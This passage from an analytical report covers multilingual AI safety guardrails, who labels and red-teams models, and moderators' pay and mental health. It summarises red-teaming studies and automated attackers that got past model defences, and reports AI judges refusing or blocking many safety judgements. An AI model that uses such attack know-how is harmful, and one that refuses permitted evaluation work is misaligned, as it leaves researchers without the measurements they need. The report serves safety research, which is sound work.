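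The effect can be large. Llama 3.1 8B's score for handling risk fell from 76.0 in English to 32.2 in the African languages, and its score for language quality fell from 74.1 to 8.4. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 for handling risk in English and 96.7 in the African languages, though the judge came from the same company. Human reviewers checked a sample in three languages and agreed with at least 87% of the judge's labels.

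A chatbot that writes Twi too poorly to help a fraudster will become more dangerous as its Twi improves, unless its developer also teaches it to refuse harmful requests in Twi. Until its Twi improves, it also gives garbled answers to people with harmless questions.

Some AI judges refused to give judgements. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed or blocked 36% of its judgements on harmful prompts in African languages, compared with 5% on harmful prompts in English. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 71% in African languages and 63% in English. Researchers who rely on such judges will find it harder to measure safety in the languages where they know least about it.

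### Why some languages do worse

Developers have far more labelled harmful text in English than in other languages, so they translate the English text. Translation tools are least reliable in low-resource languages, and they tend to turn slang into formal prose. Astroware found that over 27% of one model's Yoruba output was repetition.

Translation also loses harmful examples in particular, because the AI models used for it often refuse to translate them. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a loss of 5% to 20% of harmful records in most languages, and more in low-resource ones. Astroware discovered the problem when it found a refusal written in Swahili labeled "harmless" in its data.

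The checks on translations can fail as well. Astroware used an AI model to check that each translated prompt still made the same harmful request. In a trial with Amharic, the model wrongly rejected 29 of 30 translations. Astroware then switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so these languages got less quality control than others even though they needed more.

An imbalance in the training data can also cause false positives. The translated prompts used to train an early version of HaloGuard were all harmful, so it learned to associate unfamiliar scripts with danger. It blocked the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Astroware added translations of harmless prompts, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

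Astroware blames the remaining errors in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups mainly on a shortage of harmful examples, but its own figures don't support this well. Harmful prompts make up 30.1% of its Southeast Asian data and 28.7% of its Indic data, compared with 45.4% for English. But the share is only 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guardrail does much better. A shortage of harmful examples should also make the guardrail miss harmful prompts more than block harmless ones. Perhaps the underlying model is weaker in Thai and Hindi, but the report includes no test of this.

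Judging harms specific to a culture takes local knowledge, which instructions alone don't seem to supply. Tasawong and colleagues told three chat models to consider the relevant country's norms when judging taboo prompts. SEA-LION, whose developers had trained it on a lot of Southeast Asian text, gained 7.3 points in the regional languages. GPT-4o lost 1.5 points and Llama 3.3 lost 2.7.

### From 13 languages to 100

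A guardrail may not need training data in every language if it can apply what it learns in one language to similar ones. In *CREST*, a study from the security company Repello AI, Bansal and Mishra (2025) used an existing multilingual model to sort 100 languages into eight groups by how similarly the model represents them. They then trained a small guardrail on translated data in 13 widely used languages, including at least one from each group.

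The larger version of CREST had an average F1 score of 86.3 in English. In 11 low-resource languages that were not in its safety training, its averages ranged from 82.6 to 86.3. Training on a related language worked about as well as training on the target language. A version trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese.

These scores probably overstate how well CREST works. In some of the six tests behind the averages, such as StrongREJECT, every prompt is harmful, so a guardrail that blocked everything would get a perfect score. JailbreakBench is more informative because half of its prompts are harmless. Blocking everything would score about 67 on it, and CREST scored 78.1 in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. The non-English versions of all six tests were machine translations, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test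 that reflects local norms, the larger version of CREST scored only 56.8.

Bansal and Mishra say CREST supports 100 languages, but they give detailed results for only 24, which do not include Burmese or Amharic. This is much like Facebook's support for languages its moderators couldn't read.

Still, adding a language is cheap once the data exist. Astroware trained its smaller model in eight hours on two processors, which would cost less than $100 at rental prices of a few dollars an hour. Producing the 1.2 million prompts surely cost more. Azime and colleagues trained a guardrail of 270 million parameters on their African data, and it was competitive with models up to 30 times its size.

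### How close the parallel with moderation is

Guardrails are weak in many of the same languages where moderation was weak, and for similar reasons. These languages have brought in little revenue and have little labelled text. But guardrails start from a much higher level than Facebook did in 2014, when it had one Burmese-speaking moderator. A guardrail checks every prompt immediately, at any hour, and the better ones catch a good deal of harmful content in Burmese.

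Extending a guardrail to another language also takes less labour than extending moderation. A moderation team needs people on duty around the clock for as long as the platform operates, while a guardrail needs native speakers to write and check data and update it as slang and politics change. Those speakers can still be hard to find. Tasawong and colleagues left out Cambodia, Laos, Brunei and East Timor because they could not find annotators who met their requirements.

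Companies may not do the work even when it is inexpensive, as Facebook's slow hiring of Burmese speakers showed. A guardrail's failures are also easier to overlook than a moderator's. Moderators in Manila told Facebook that they could not read Burmese, but OpenAI's filter gave the Burmese prompts low scores, just as it would harmless ones. Tasawong and colleagues separately checked three guardrails and found that they usually gave "sensitive" texts very high or very low scores. An operator could not rely on those scores to pick out the doubtful cases for human review.

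None of these tests shows whether vendors build worse guardrails than clients do. Lakera's commercial guardrail scored 8 points lower in Burmese than in English, and OpenAI's scored 30 points lower, but the two differ in their underlying models, training data and scoring systems. The study also doesn't include information on who labelled the data for either.

Besides equal budgets and instructions, a fair comparison would need vendors and in-house teams to start from the same model and cover the same languages. Native speakers outside both groups would write the test prompts and keep them secret so that no team could train its guardrail on them. The researchers would then set each guardrail's threshold to block the same share of harmless prompts in every language, perhaps 2%, and compare how many harmful prompts each one missed. Distinguishing a 5% miss rate from a 10% miss rate would take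 roughly 400 harmful prompts per language. The comparison would need several vendors and several in-house teams, because a difference between a single vendor and a single in-house team might only reflect which had the better engineers. Half of the teams on each side should also have a separate target for each language, to show how much the results depend on what the client asks for.

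## Experiments on who labels and who red-teams

Vendors and in-house teams may build different safety products because they hire different people. Several experiments have measured how much results depend on who labels a text or attacks a model. These experiments bear on outsourcing only where it changes who does the work or how those workers are paid, because they do not compare a vendor's workers with a client's own employees.

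### One annotator, two ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether annotators have stable opinions to record. They argue that someone who has never thought about a subject may make up a rating on the spot, and that developers then train models on it as if it were a settled preference. Survey researchers have known about this problem since the 1960s, when they found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question a few months apart.

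Most of the paper's evidence comes from two existing datasets. In one, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same annotators had rated, giving 673 comparisons from 100 people. They judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. For those pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of comparisons, but by more than 30 in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same help.

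The second request was phrased as maximising the reactor's power output, which can sound like ordinary engineering to someone who knows nothing about reactors. That annotator may have had a stable view about sabotage but failed to recognise it here. A nuclear engineer would probably have given both requests a high score, so this looks like a case where expertise would change the label.

There are only three pairs of equivalent prompts, and the researchers themselves decided which prompts were equivalent. The results for the other four pairs, where one prompt should score higher, are less reliable. The paper reports 240 differences of 15 points or more in the whole set, but its breakdown implies about 255 differences of 16 to 30 points in those four pairs alone.

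The other dataset, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot answers, and some people rated the same exchange more than once. In 44 cases their scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to content that gave people nothing to have an opinion about. Unstable ratings probably do little harm to a safety filter when they are of greetings, but could do more when they are of dangerous requests.

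In PluriHarms these errors tended in one direction, so they would not cancel out in a large dataset. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results don't prove the consistent annotators were right, since a person who rates nearly everything at 100 is also very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better model.

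Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a client can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person. There is also no obvious reason why its own employees would be immune. The client could have annotators rate a few prompts twice, with the wording changed the second time, which the paper recommends as a cheap start. Writing this check into a vendor's contract would let the client measure an aspect of quality it otherwise can't see. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about measured tasks would apply here too, because a vendor could raise its consistency score by teaching annotators to rate anything doubtful as harmful.

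### Labels from members of the targeted group

An annotator's background can affect what they notice, even if it may not predict how consistent they are. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*, with 313 people living in the United States. In January 2024, 225 of them red-teamed a chatbot in 8,360 conversations and 286 labelled the results; many did both. The researchers usually gave conversations targeting people of a particular race or gender to annotators from that group, but deliberately gave some to outsiders. They also split the attacks on each group between members and outsiders.

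| Measure | Members of the group | Outsiders | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators who saw a breach of the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Annotators who saw a breach of the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | No |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | No |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | No |

At these rates, outsiders labelling 1,000 conversations for hate speech would pass about 90 that members of the group would flag. Some of that gap could come from differences between the conversations, because only 17% of them had annotators of both kinds. Members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's prejudiced remark.

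Belonging to the group helped people recognise hate speech but did not clearly help them provoke it. The difference between 41% and 35% might be a small real advantage that the study could not confirm. Still, if a client can find only a few people from a targeted group, these results suggest having them judge outputs while others write most of the attacks.

A vendor with workers in many places may find suitable annotators more easily than an AI company would among its own staff, but one that recruits everyone in one city may do worse, as Facebook's mostly Moroccan reviewers did with Yemeni and Gulf Arabic. The experiment can't show how much language matters, because everyone worked in English. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, most red-teaming datasets also use English prompts, and institutions in the Global North create the overwhelming majority of AI datasets.

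### The cost of provoking insults about oneself

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured how red-teaming affects members of the stereotyped group. Their 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as less able. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini disparage people like them.

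The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 hard to classify. Many drew on slights they had suffered or witnessed. One, a private tutor, knew that parents in a wealthy area preferred tutors from prestigious universities, and built a scenario around such a parent. Several believed that an outsider couldn't have asked such pointed questions.

They may be right, but the study had no outsiders for comparison. The DeepMind results give some reason for doubt, although almost everyone in the United States knows the country's stereotypes about race and gender. Inside knowledge could matter more for a local prejudice that few foreigners have heard of.

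Participants' distress rose during the session. The average increase was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which counts as a large effect. Their negative feelings increased by a similar amount. They also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, but their individual self-esteem did not change measurably. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One said that when the AI spoke, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

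Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and many were proud of helping to protect others. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of insults about participants' own groups from the effect of reading any harmful text or doing a demanding task. It also didn't follow up with participants to see how long the distress lasted.

As with other distressing red teaming, this harm comes mainly from the task, but working conditions could make it better or worse. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Participants could stop at any time with full pay, and one did. A gig worker paid only for successful attacks would have a reason to continue. Kim and colleagues suggest rewarding people for recording good answers, because in their study a participant succeeded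 only when the chatbot insulted them.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is one of the most detailed public accounts of paid red teaming. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through the gig platform Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. These workers produced 38,961 attacks on chatbots of several sizes and designs. After each message they sent, they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one.

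Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Anthropic found that they could complete at least two sets an hour, which would earn them at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

Because they were paid per task, some Mechanical Turk workers reused one template for insults, filling in different words each time. This is the clearest effect of contract terms in any of these experiments, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts it. Hourly pay would have weakened the incentive to do this, even if Anthropic had stayed on the same platform.

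The study's other weaknesses concern the workers' knowledge and would apply to any non-experts, including employees. Some workers asked the models for instructions for making bombs or drugs, but Anthropic did not know whether these workers could tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. Nobody in the crowd tried to get the models to write harmful code, and Anthropic's staff found a kind of attack missing from the crowd's data. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects what those people thought to try.

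Anthropic then had Upwork reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks again, with three reviewers for each. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the original attacker and the three reviewers on a five-point scale. It rose to 0.55 when the researchers left out the attacker and reduced the scale to success or failure. Weidinger and colleagues later measured agreement of 0.50 with a similar statistic, even though they used better matched annotators and more precise rules. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the questions themselves.

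These noisy judgements were still useful. Anthropic trained a reward model on the workers' choices and used it to select the least harmful of 16 candidate replies. By the workers' own ratings, this version of the chatbot was the hardest to attack, though partly because it tended to give evasive answers.

Anthropic based its protections on interviews with people who had worked in content moderation and similar fields. Attackers received warnings and chose their own topics. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with the research staff. In a survey, reviewers rated how upset they felt at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. Only 15 answered, and those who felt worst may have been the least likely to respond or stay. The results are far milder than those of the Korean study, in which people could not avoid the subject that hurt them.

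Ganguli and colleagues put the crowdworkers' pay at $60,000 or more, or about $1.50 per attack. Engineers and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold. If that estimate is right, Anthropic could have doubled the crowdworkers' pay for about a tenth more overall. Low pay in this kind of work may save a client less than it seems to.

### How Anthropic's testing has changed

By September 2026, Anthropic was using crowdworkers alongside specialists and automated attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company hires people through data work platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. Anthropic requires these platforms to follow its wellness standards and says it works only with those committed to fair pay. The paragraph on these workers doesn't give their number, pay or location, or name the platforms. Anthropic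 disclosed much more about its crowdworkers in 2022.

To test long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts now write a description of an imaginary user, including aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. In the test on influence operations, 16 descriptions produced 160 conversations. This lets a few experts do work that might once have needed a crowd. But if an expert overlooks some kind of manipulation, all the conversations based on that expert's description will probably leave it out too.

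Outside firms also tested the model's defences against misuse for hacking. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, or nearly 90 an hour, so its testers presumably used software to write or send many of them. They got no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but got four when they also used a weaker model. Anthropic says all the successful approaches needed "substantial manual iteration". Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that got useful information from 2 of 200 chat queries. These firms worked on different tasks, so their results don't show whether people or software did better.

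Gray Swan trained its attacker partly on techniques from its public contests, so the contestants' work became part of a product that can attack new models without them.

### Can automation replace the people?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attempts at the same challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most of them, especially those that required systematic searching. People sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning. Users who know how to automate an attack may also be more skilled in other ways, which would exaggerate the software's advantage. But AI models have improved greatly since April 2025, so people may have lost some of their advantage on the creative challenges.

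A challenge also has a known goal, which makes success easy to check. Somebody still has to decide which harms to look for and whether an insulting or misleading answer counts as harmful. In the DeepMind study, people spent 1,614 hours attacking the chatbot and 1,622 hours labelling the conversations. Software that wrote every attack would have saved only about half of those hours, unless it could also label the conversations.

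AI models already do some labelling, as Azime and colleagues' judge did in the African languages. Close agreement between such a judge and people is reassuring only if the people's judgements are sound. An AI judge trained on the ratings in PluriHarms could learn to give more weight to the wording of a dangerous request than to its meaning, and would repeat that mistake across millions of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their criticism to AI judges for this reason.

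Annotators can also use AI. The Mechanical Turk workers who reused templates in 2022 were trying to complete more tasks per hour, and a chatbot is now a faster way to do that. If annotators pasted in a chatbot's answers, the client would be paying for human judgement but getting a second AI's opinion. A chatbot from the same family as the model under test could also miss the same problems as that model. Staff working from home could do this too, but payment by the task makes it more tempting, and the client is less likely to notice if a vendor manages the workers.

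Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, treat the automation of content moderation as a warning. They argue that early automation may have led platforms, which wanted to cut costs and review more posts, to demand more speed from moderators without giving them more support. Filters that flagged harmless posts could also create more work for the people checking them. The researchers want software that helps people get better at red teaming, for instance by producing variations on an expert's prompt. Their article is a commentary with no new experiment, and two of its four authors work at Microsoft, which does red teaming itself.

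Mary Gray, one of those authors, has also argued with Siddharth Suri that automation moves human work rather than removing it. Much of the evidence fits this. At Anthropic, some of the work has moved from crowdworkers inventing attacks to experts describing imaginary users, and at Gray Swan, it has moved to people whose past attacks train the software. But the argument doesn't cover how much work remains or who gets it. Sixteen descriptions from policy experts could replace many hours of gig work, and a gig worker who loses those hours is unlikely to get the expert's job. Anthropic doesn't publish how many hours of human work it buys, so outsiders can't tell whether the total has gone up or down since 2022.

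People seem hardest to replace where a developer has no earlier examples to learn from. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said human experts must supply the first examples and principles for a new field before anyone can train an automated red-teaming tool for it. The same should be true of a language or local prejudice that existing datasets leave out. Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests cover seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean but not Burmese or Amharic. Extending the tests properly to Burmese and Amharic would take people who know those languages and their insults and threats.

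## Studies of the workers' pay, health and conditions

Anyone who extends a safety test to Burmese or Amharic will have to read and write insults and threats in those languages, perhaps for hours a day. Researchers have studied how safety work and similar jobs affect people's incomes and health, but rarely both at once. The best evidence on income comes from a randomised trial, which can show cause and effect. The evidence on health comes mainly from surveys, which can show how many workers are unwell but not how many would have been unwell in another job.

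### A randomised trial of jobs in Nairobi

*Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) followed 1,115 young people who had applied for a free course at Sama, the vendor that later moderated Facebook from Nairobi. The course taught basic digital skills for five hours a day over ten days. The researchers randomly assigned 281 applicants to a control group that received nothing, 286 to the course alone, and 548 to the course followed by a referral for a job at Sama. The last group is the largest because Sama won a big contract during the study and needed to hire quickly.

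After about two and a half years, people in the job group were earning 37% more a month than the control group, according to *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials. The gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. Much of it came from having more work, since the job group worked about a fifth more hours and earned only about an eighth more per hour. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points below the control group's 30%. They also had more savings and reported higher life satisfaction.

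Only about half of the job group ever worked at Sama, because applicants still had to pass interviews. The 37% average includes people who didn't get or take a job there, so the gain for those who did was probably much larger. People who took the course without a referral were earning less than the control group after 16 months, perhaps because they were holding out for digital jobs, but by the end of the study there was no clear difference.

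Sama was a partner in the trial and supplied the applicants, the course and the jobs. Random assignment prevented it from picking the applicants most likely to succeed. But the results come from one employer, which paid about two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage and provided health care and a pension. They are weak evidence about gig platforms that offer none of this.

The trial also wasn't designed to measure the effects of traumatic material. Atkin and colleagues describe the work as tagging images, classifying data and similar tasks for clients such as Google and Walmart, and don't mention moderation. Their surveys asked about income, work and life satisfaction, but the published results include no measure of trauma. Because the trial compared a job at Sama with whatever else young people in Nairobi could find, it is good evidence that outsourced data work can make poor workers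 better off, but it doesn't show whether employment by the client itself would have made them better off still.

### Surveys of moderators

Post-traumatic stress disorder, or PTSD, involves intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and persistent fear or low mood after a traumatic event. Under the manual that American psychiatrists use, repeated exposure to the details of other people's trauma can count as a cause, but exposure through a screen counts only if it is part of a job. Secondary trauma is a broader term for trauma symptoms that people develop through contact with other people's suffering.

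Few researchers have measured moderators' mental health, and they don't agree on what to measure, according to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025). The most thorough study is *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 moderators recruited by email through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also covered 19 moderators around Seattle and a local comparison group of 26 people who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. The two Seattle groups were similar in age, education and pay. Everyone completed standard questionnaires, and trained interviewers also made clinical diagnoses of the Seattle participants.

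| Measure | Moderators abroad (166) | Seattle moderators (19) | Seattle comparison group (26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | No interviews | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | No interviews | 15.8% | 0% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
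| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Five of the 19 Seattle moderators scored above the PTSD questionnaire's cut-off, but interviewers diagnosed only one with PTSD. If the questionnaire overstated PTSD by the same factor abroad, the rate there would be about 5% rather than 26%. This correction is very rough because so few people were interviewed.

Gauthier and colleagues point out that the questionnaire rates are well above the rates of PTSD and depression in the general population. But the population figures come from diagnoses, so the comparison makes moderators look worse than they would if everyone had taken the same test. The Seattle comparison group also scored highly, even though its members did not expect to see anything distressing at work.

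The differences between the two Seattle groups are less certain than they look. The paper reports that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three moderators had one, and nobody in the comparison group did. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the paper's test, gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Three months later, the groups no longer differed in mood disorders. Interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe, but they rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators qualified and only one person in the comparison group did, so most of the comparison group seem to have scored zero automatically.

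The evidence on physical symptoms such as headaches and stomach trouble is stronger, since nearly all the moderators had them, as did half of the comparison group. Moderators were also about twice as likely to have had major depression at some point in their lives. The study did not examine anyone before they became a moderator, so some of them may have been depressed before they started.

Higher pay did not obviously protect moderators. Most of those in Seattle earned at least $90,000 a year, while nearly four-fifths of those abroad earned $30,000 or less, yet the two groups had almost the same rate of probable PTSD. But the Seattle group is so small that its true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. It is also too small to compare moderators who worked for vendors with the 42% who worked directly for a technology company.

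*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) has a better sample of a single workforce, covering 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that provides moderation for the entertainment industry. The high response rate reduces the risk of bias, since people whose work has hurt them may be keener to answer a survey about it. On a ten-question measure of distress, 24% of the moderators scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 35% in the researchers' earlier anonymous online survey. That suggests open surveys may overstate the problem, but the moderators in the newer sample were also younger, newer to the job and mostly based in Asia.

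Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on this 40-point measure than those who saw it less often. They also had more secondary trauma. The earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found a similar pattern. These results are some evidence that the material itself does harm, but moderators in the newer survey reported how often they saw content they personally found distressing. Someone who is already unwell may find more of the same material distressing.

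### Diagnoses of former moderators in Kenya

The most serious illness in these studies and reports is among people who moderated Facebook for Sama. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD and other conditions. Lawyers for the moderators filed his reports in December 2024 in their lawsuit against Meta and Sama. A short news item, *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*, says that 81% had severe symptoms of PTSD and that some reported substance misuse or the breakdown of their marriages.

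These are a psychiatrist's diagnoses, so in that respect they are better evidence than questionnaire scores. But they can't show how common PTSD was among Sama's moderators, because people who felt ill had more reason to join the lawsuit and be examined. The 81% therefore can't be compared with the 5% from the Seattle interviews as if both were rates for moderators in general.

The number of diagnoses is still large. Even if as many as 1,000 people had moderated Facebook for Sama, and none of those who weren't examined was ill, the people diagnosed would be 14% of the total.

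The diagnoses also leave the cause of the illness uncertain. The moderators had watched videos of murders, suicides and child abuse, which is a very plausible cause of PTSD. Losing the job, money troubles or earlier traumas could have made it worse. In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Kanyanya said that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they had stopped moderating. This suggests that the illness was more than a short-lived reaction, but without examinations from before the job or a comparison group, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

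### People who label data and attack AI models

There is much less evidence on AI safety labour. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied moderators, data labellers and red teamers together, through a survey of 67 people, interviews with 22 and workshops with 14. Of those surveyed, 37% did more than one of these kinds of work. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and they recruited participants through contacts and through companies that passed on the invitation. More than three-quarters of those surveyed were full-time employees, so the results probably describe people with better conditions than many gig workers have.

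On average, participants rated their sleep between fair and good, and they rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. People who spent more hours at a stretch on such content slept worse, with a correlation of 0.43, which would account for a little under a fifth of the variation in sleep quality. In written answers, a few people described more serious effects, including feeling guilty outside working hours and being unable to watch films that involve violence or danger to children.

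Red teamers in the survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most of the whole sample spent 30 to 40. Several also described distress from producing the material. One had to immerse themselves in white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. Zhang and colleagues found that the better some people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

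People can suffer moral injury when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. A moderator might suffer it after having to leave up a cruel post because it breaks no rule. Unlike secondary trauma, which comes from contact with someone else's suffering, moral injury can come from writing about imaginary people, because the writer chose to write the text.

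Pendse and colleagues argue that playing an attacker is psychologically different from viewing what attackers have made. They cite studies of American veterans in which those who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms, even after researchers controlled for their exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and anxiety. But soldiers and slaughterhouse workers actually kill, while a red teamer knows that the chatbot is not a person.

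A virtual-reality experiment that the paper cites comes closer to red teaming. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, including some when she communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that attacking a chatbot can be upsetting, but brief stress in a laboratory is very different from lasting injury. Pendse and colleagues did not measure red teamers' health. *AURA* asked workshop participants which problems seemed true to them, and moral injury was among those that drew the least agreement.

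The most unpleasant work may go to people who cannot refuse it. *Organization Matters*, based on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, found that harmful material often went to interns, recent graduates and women. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. In a government project, six junior red teamers tested a system that 17 senior engineers were defending.

A woman at one e-commerce company told the interviewers that the people checking AI-generated pornography there had once been mostly men. She said that after men who were uncomfortable with the work moved to other tasks or left, managers gave it to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is one person's account, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, so it can't show how common the practice is.

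Most of the organisations in the study offered no formal psychological support. A red teamer at an outside testing firm said staff had to look after their own mental health. The woman at the e-commerce company also said companies had hired large outside teams to label harmful material because there was so much AI output. Outsourcing can therefore move distressing work to people with little power to refuse it, as can assigning the work to a company's own interns.

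### Which protections help

The evidence that limiting exposure protects moderators is mixed. Unlike Spence and DeMarco, Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link between exposure and symptoms. They measured exposure in hours a day, and most of their moderators saw distressing material for four hours or less, perhaps because their employers already limited it, so they couldn't compare short exposure with very long exposure. Spence and DeMarco compared people who saw such material daily with people who saw it less often. Those who saw it weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those who rarely saw it.

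Both results could be true if whole days away from distressing material help more than a slightly shorter shift. A vendor could test this by randomly assigning some moderators to alternate days of graphic and ordinary content, and others to see the same total amount of graphic content spread evenly over the week.

Many employers also try to make the material less distressing. Meta lets moderators blur images or turn them grey. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier studies, blurring and filters reduced negative feelings without slowing the work. But *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research, by some of the same team, in which blurring and greyscale did not reduce harm.

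McDonough and colleagues tested another popular piece of advice, imagining bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. They asked 202 online workers to judge 32 images, many of them graphic, and told about half to imagine the glass. The two groups did not differ measurably in intrusive thoughts, anxiety or mood. The experiment might have missed a small benefit, and one session is very different from months of moderation. Still, employers who teach this technique have no good evidence that it works. The same paper describes a study in which moderators looked at cheerful pictures, such as baby animals, during breaks, and the experienced moderators became more stressed.

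Some evidence suggests that counselling helps. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, although they were no less distressed overall. Six in ten moderators said the services made them feel valued or heard. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, either because they had nowhere safe to take their problems or because distress makes people more worried. A vendor could remove one reason for the worry by having an outside provider run the service and keep its records.

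Everyone in the *AURA* survey said that professional support was available, but only 72% had used it, including five of the nine red teamers. One interviewee said that wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors". This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that outsourced workers get less support than the employees they work beside. Another interviewee found the sessions a waste of time and could not discuss problems from outside work in them.

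The vendor TaskUs has published the longest study of a support programme. Savio and colleagues, who all work there, followed 311 moderators who were offered regular sessions on coping with stress. Average scores for secondary traumatic stress stayed almost level at around 21 over about a year on the job, on a scale from 10 to 50 where 22 or below is low. Burnout rose slightly, and satisfaction from helping people fell slightly.

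These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the programme worked, because there was no comparison group. Only 131 of the 311 completed the third survey. The other 180 had started with somewhat worse scores, averaging 21.8 for secondary traumatic stress against 20.2 for those who stayed in the study. Some had probably left the company, and any who resigned because they became ill would be missing from the later averages. Others had not yet worked there long enough or chose not to respond. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits that predict trouble with the work.

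Whatever the effect of the programme in the TaskUs study, attendance at its sessions was 80% to 90%. The company paid moderators to attend during their shifts. In an *AURA* workshop, by contrast, one participant said they would be less likely to attend a career event if it took time from their assigned production hours. A client that wants workers to use the support can write the contract so that support time doesn't count against the vendor's targets.

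Support from colleagues, friends and family also seems to help. Among the moderators abroad whom Gauthier and colleagues studied, those who had told more people about their work had fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression. This may be because healthier people talk more, and the smaller Seattle sample did not show the same link. Still, the result is a reason to write non-disclosure agreements narrowly, so that they protect users' information but let moderators tell their families what they do. One red teamer in *AURA* found it helpful to learn in group therapy that colleagues were having similar experiences. The same person liked working from prepared prompts because the offensive ideas were then not their own.

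Letting people decline certain material protects them but can leave their coworkers to review it. At the Chinese e-commerce company, the men avoided reviewing pornography because it made them uncomfortable, so the women had to do it. Opt-outs work better if the vendor has enough staff to share the work that others decline, and if people who decline a task keep their pay and their chances of promotion. An intern who wants a permanent job may not feel free to decline anything.

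### Whether distress affects decisions

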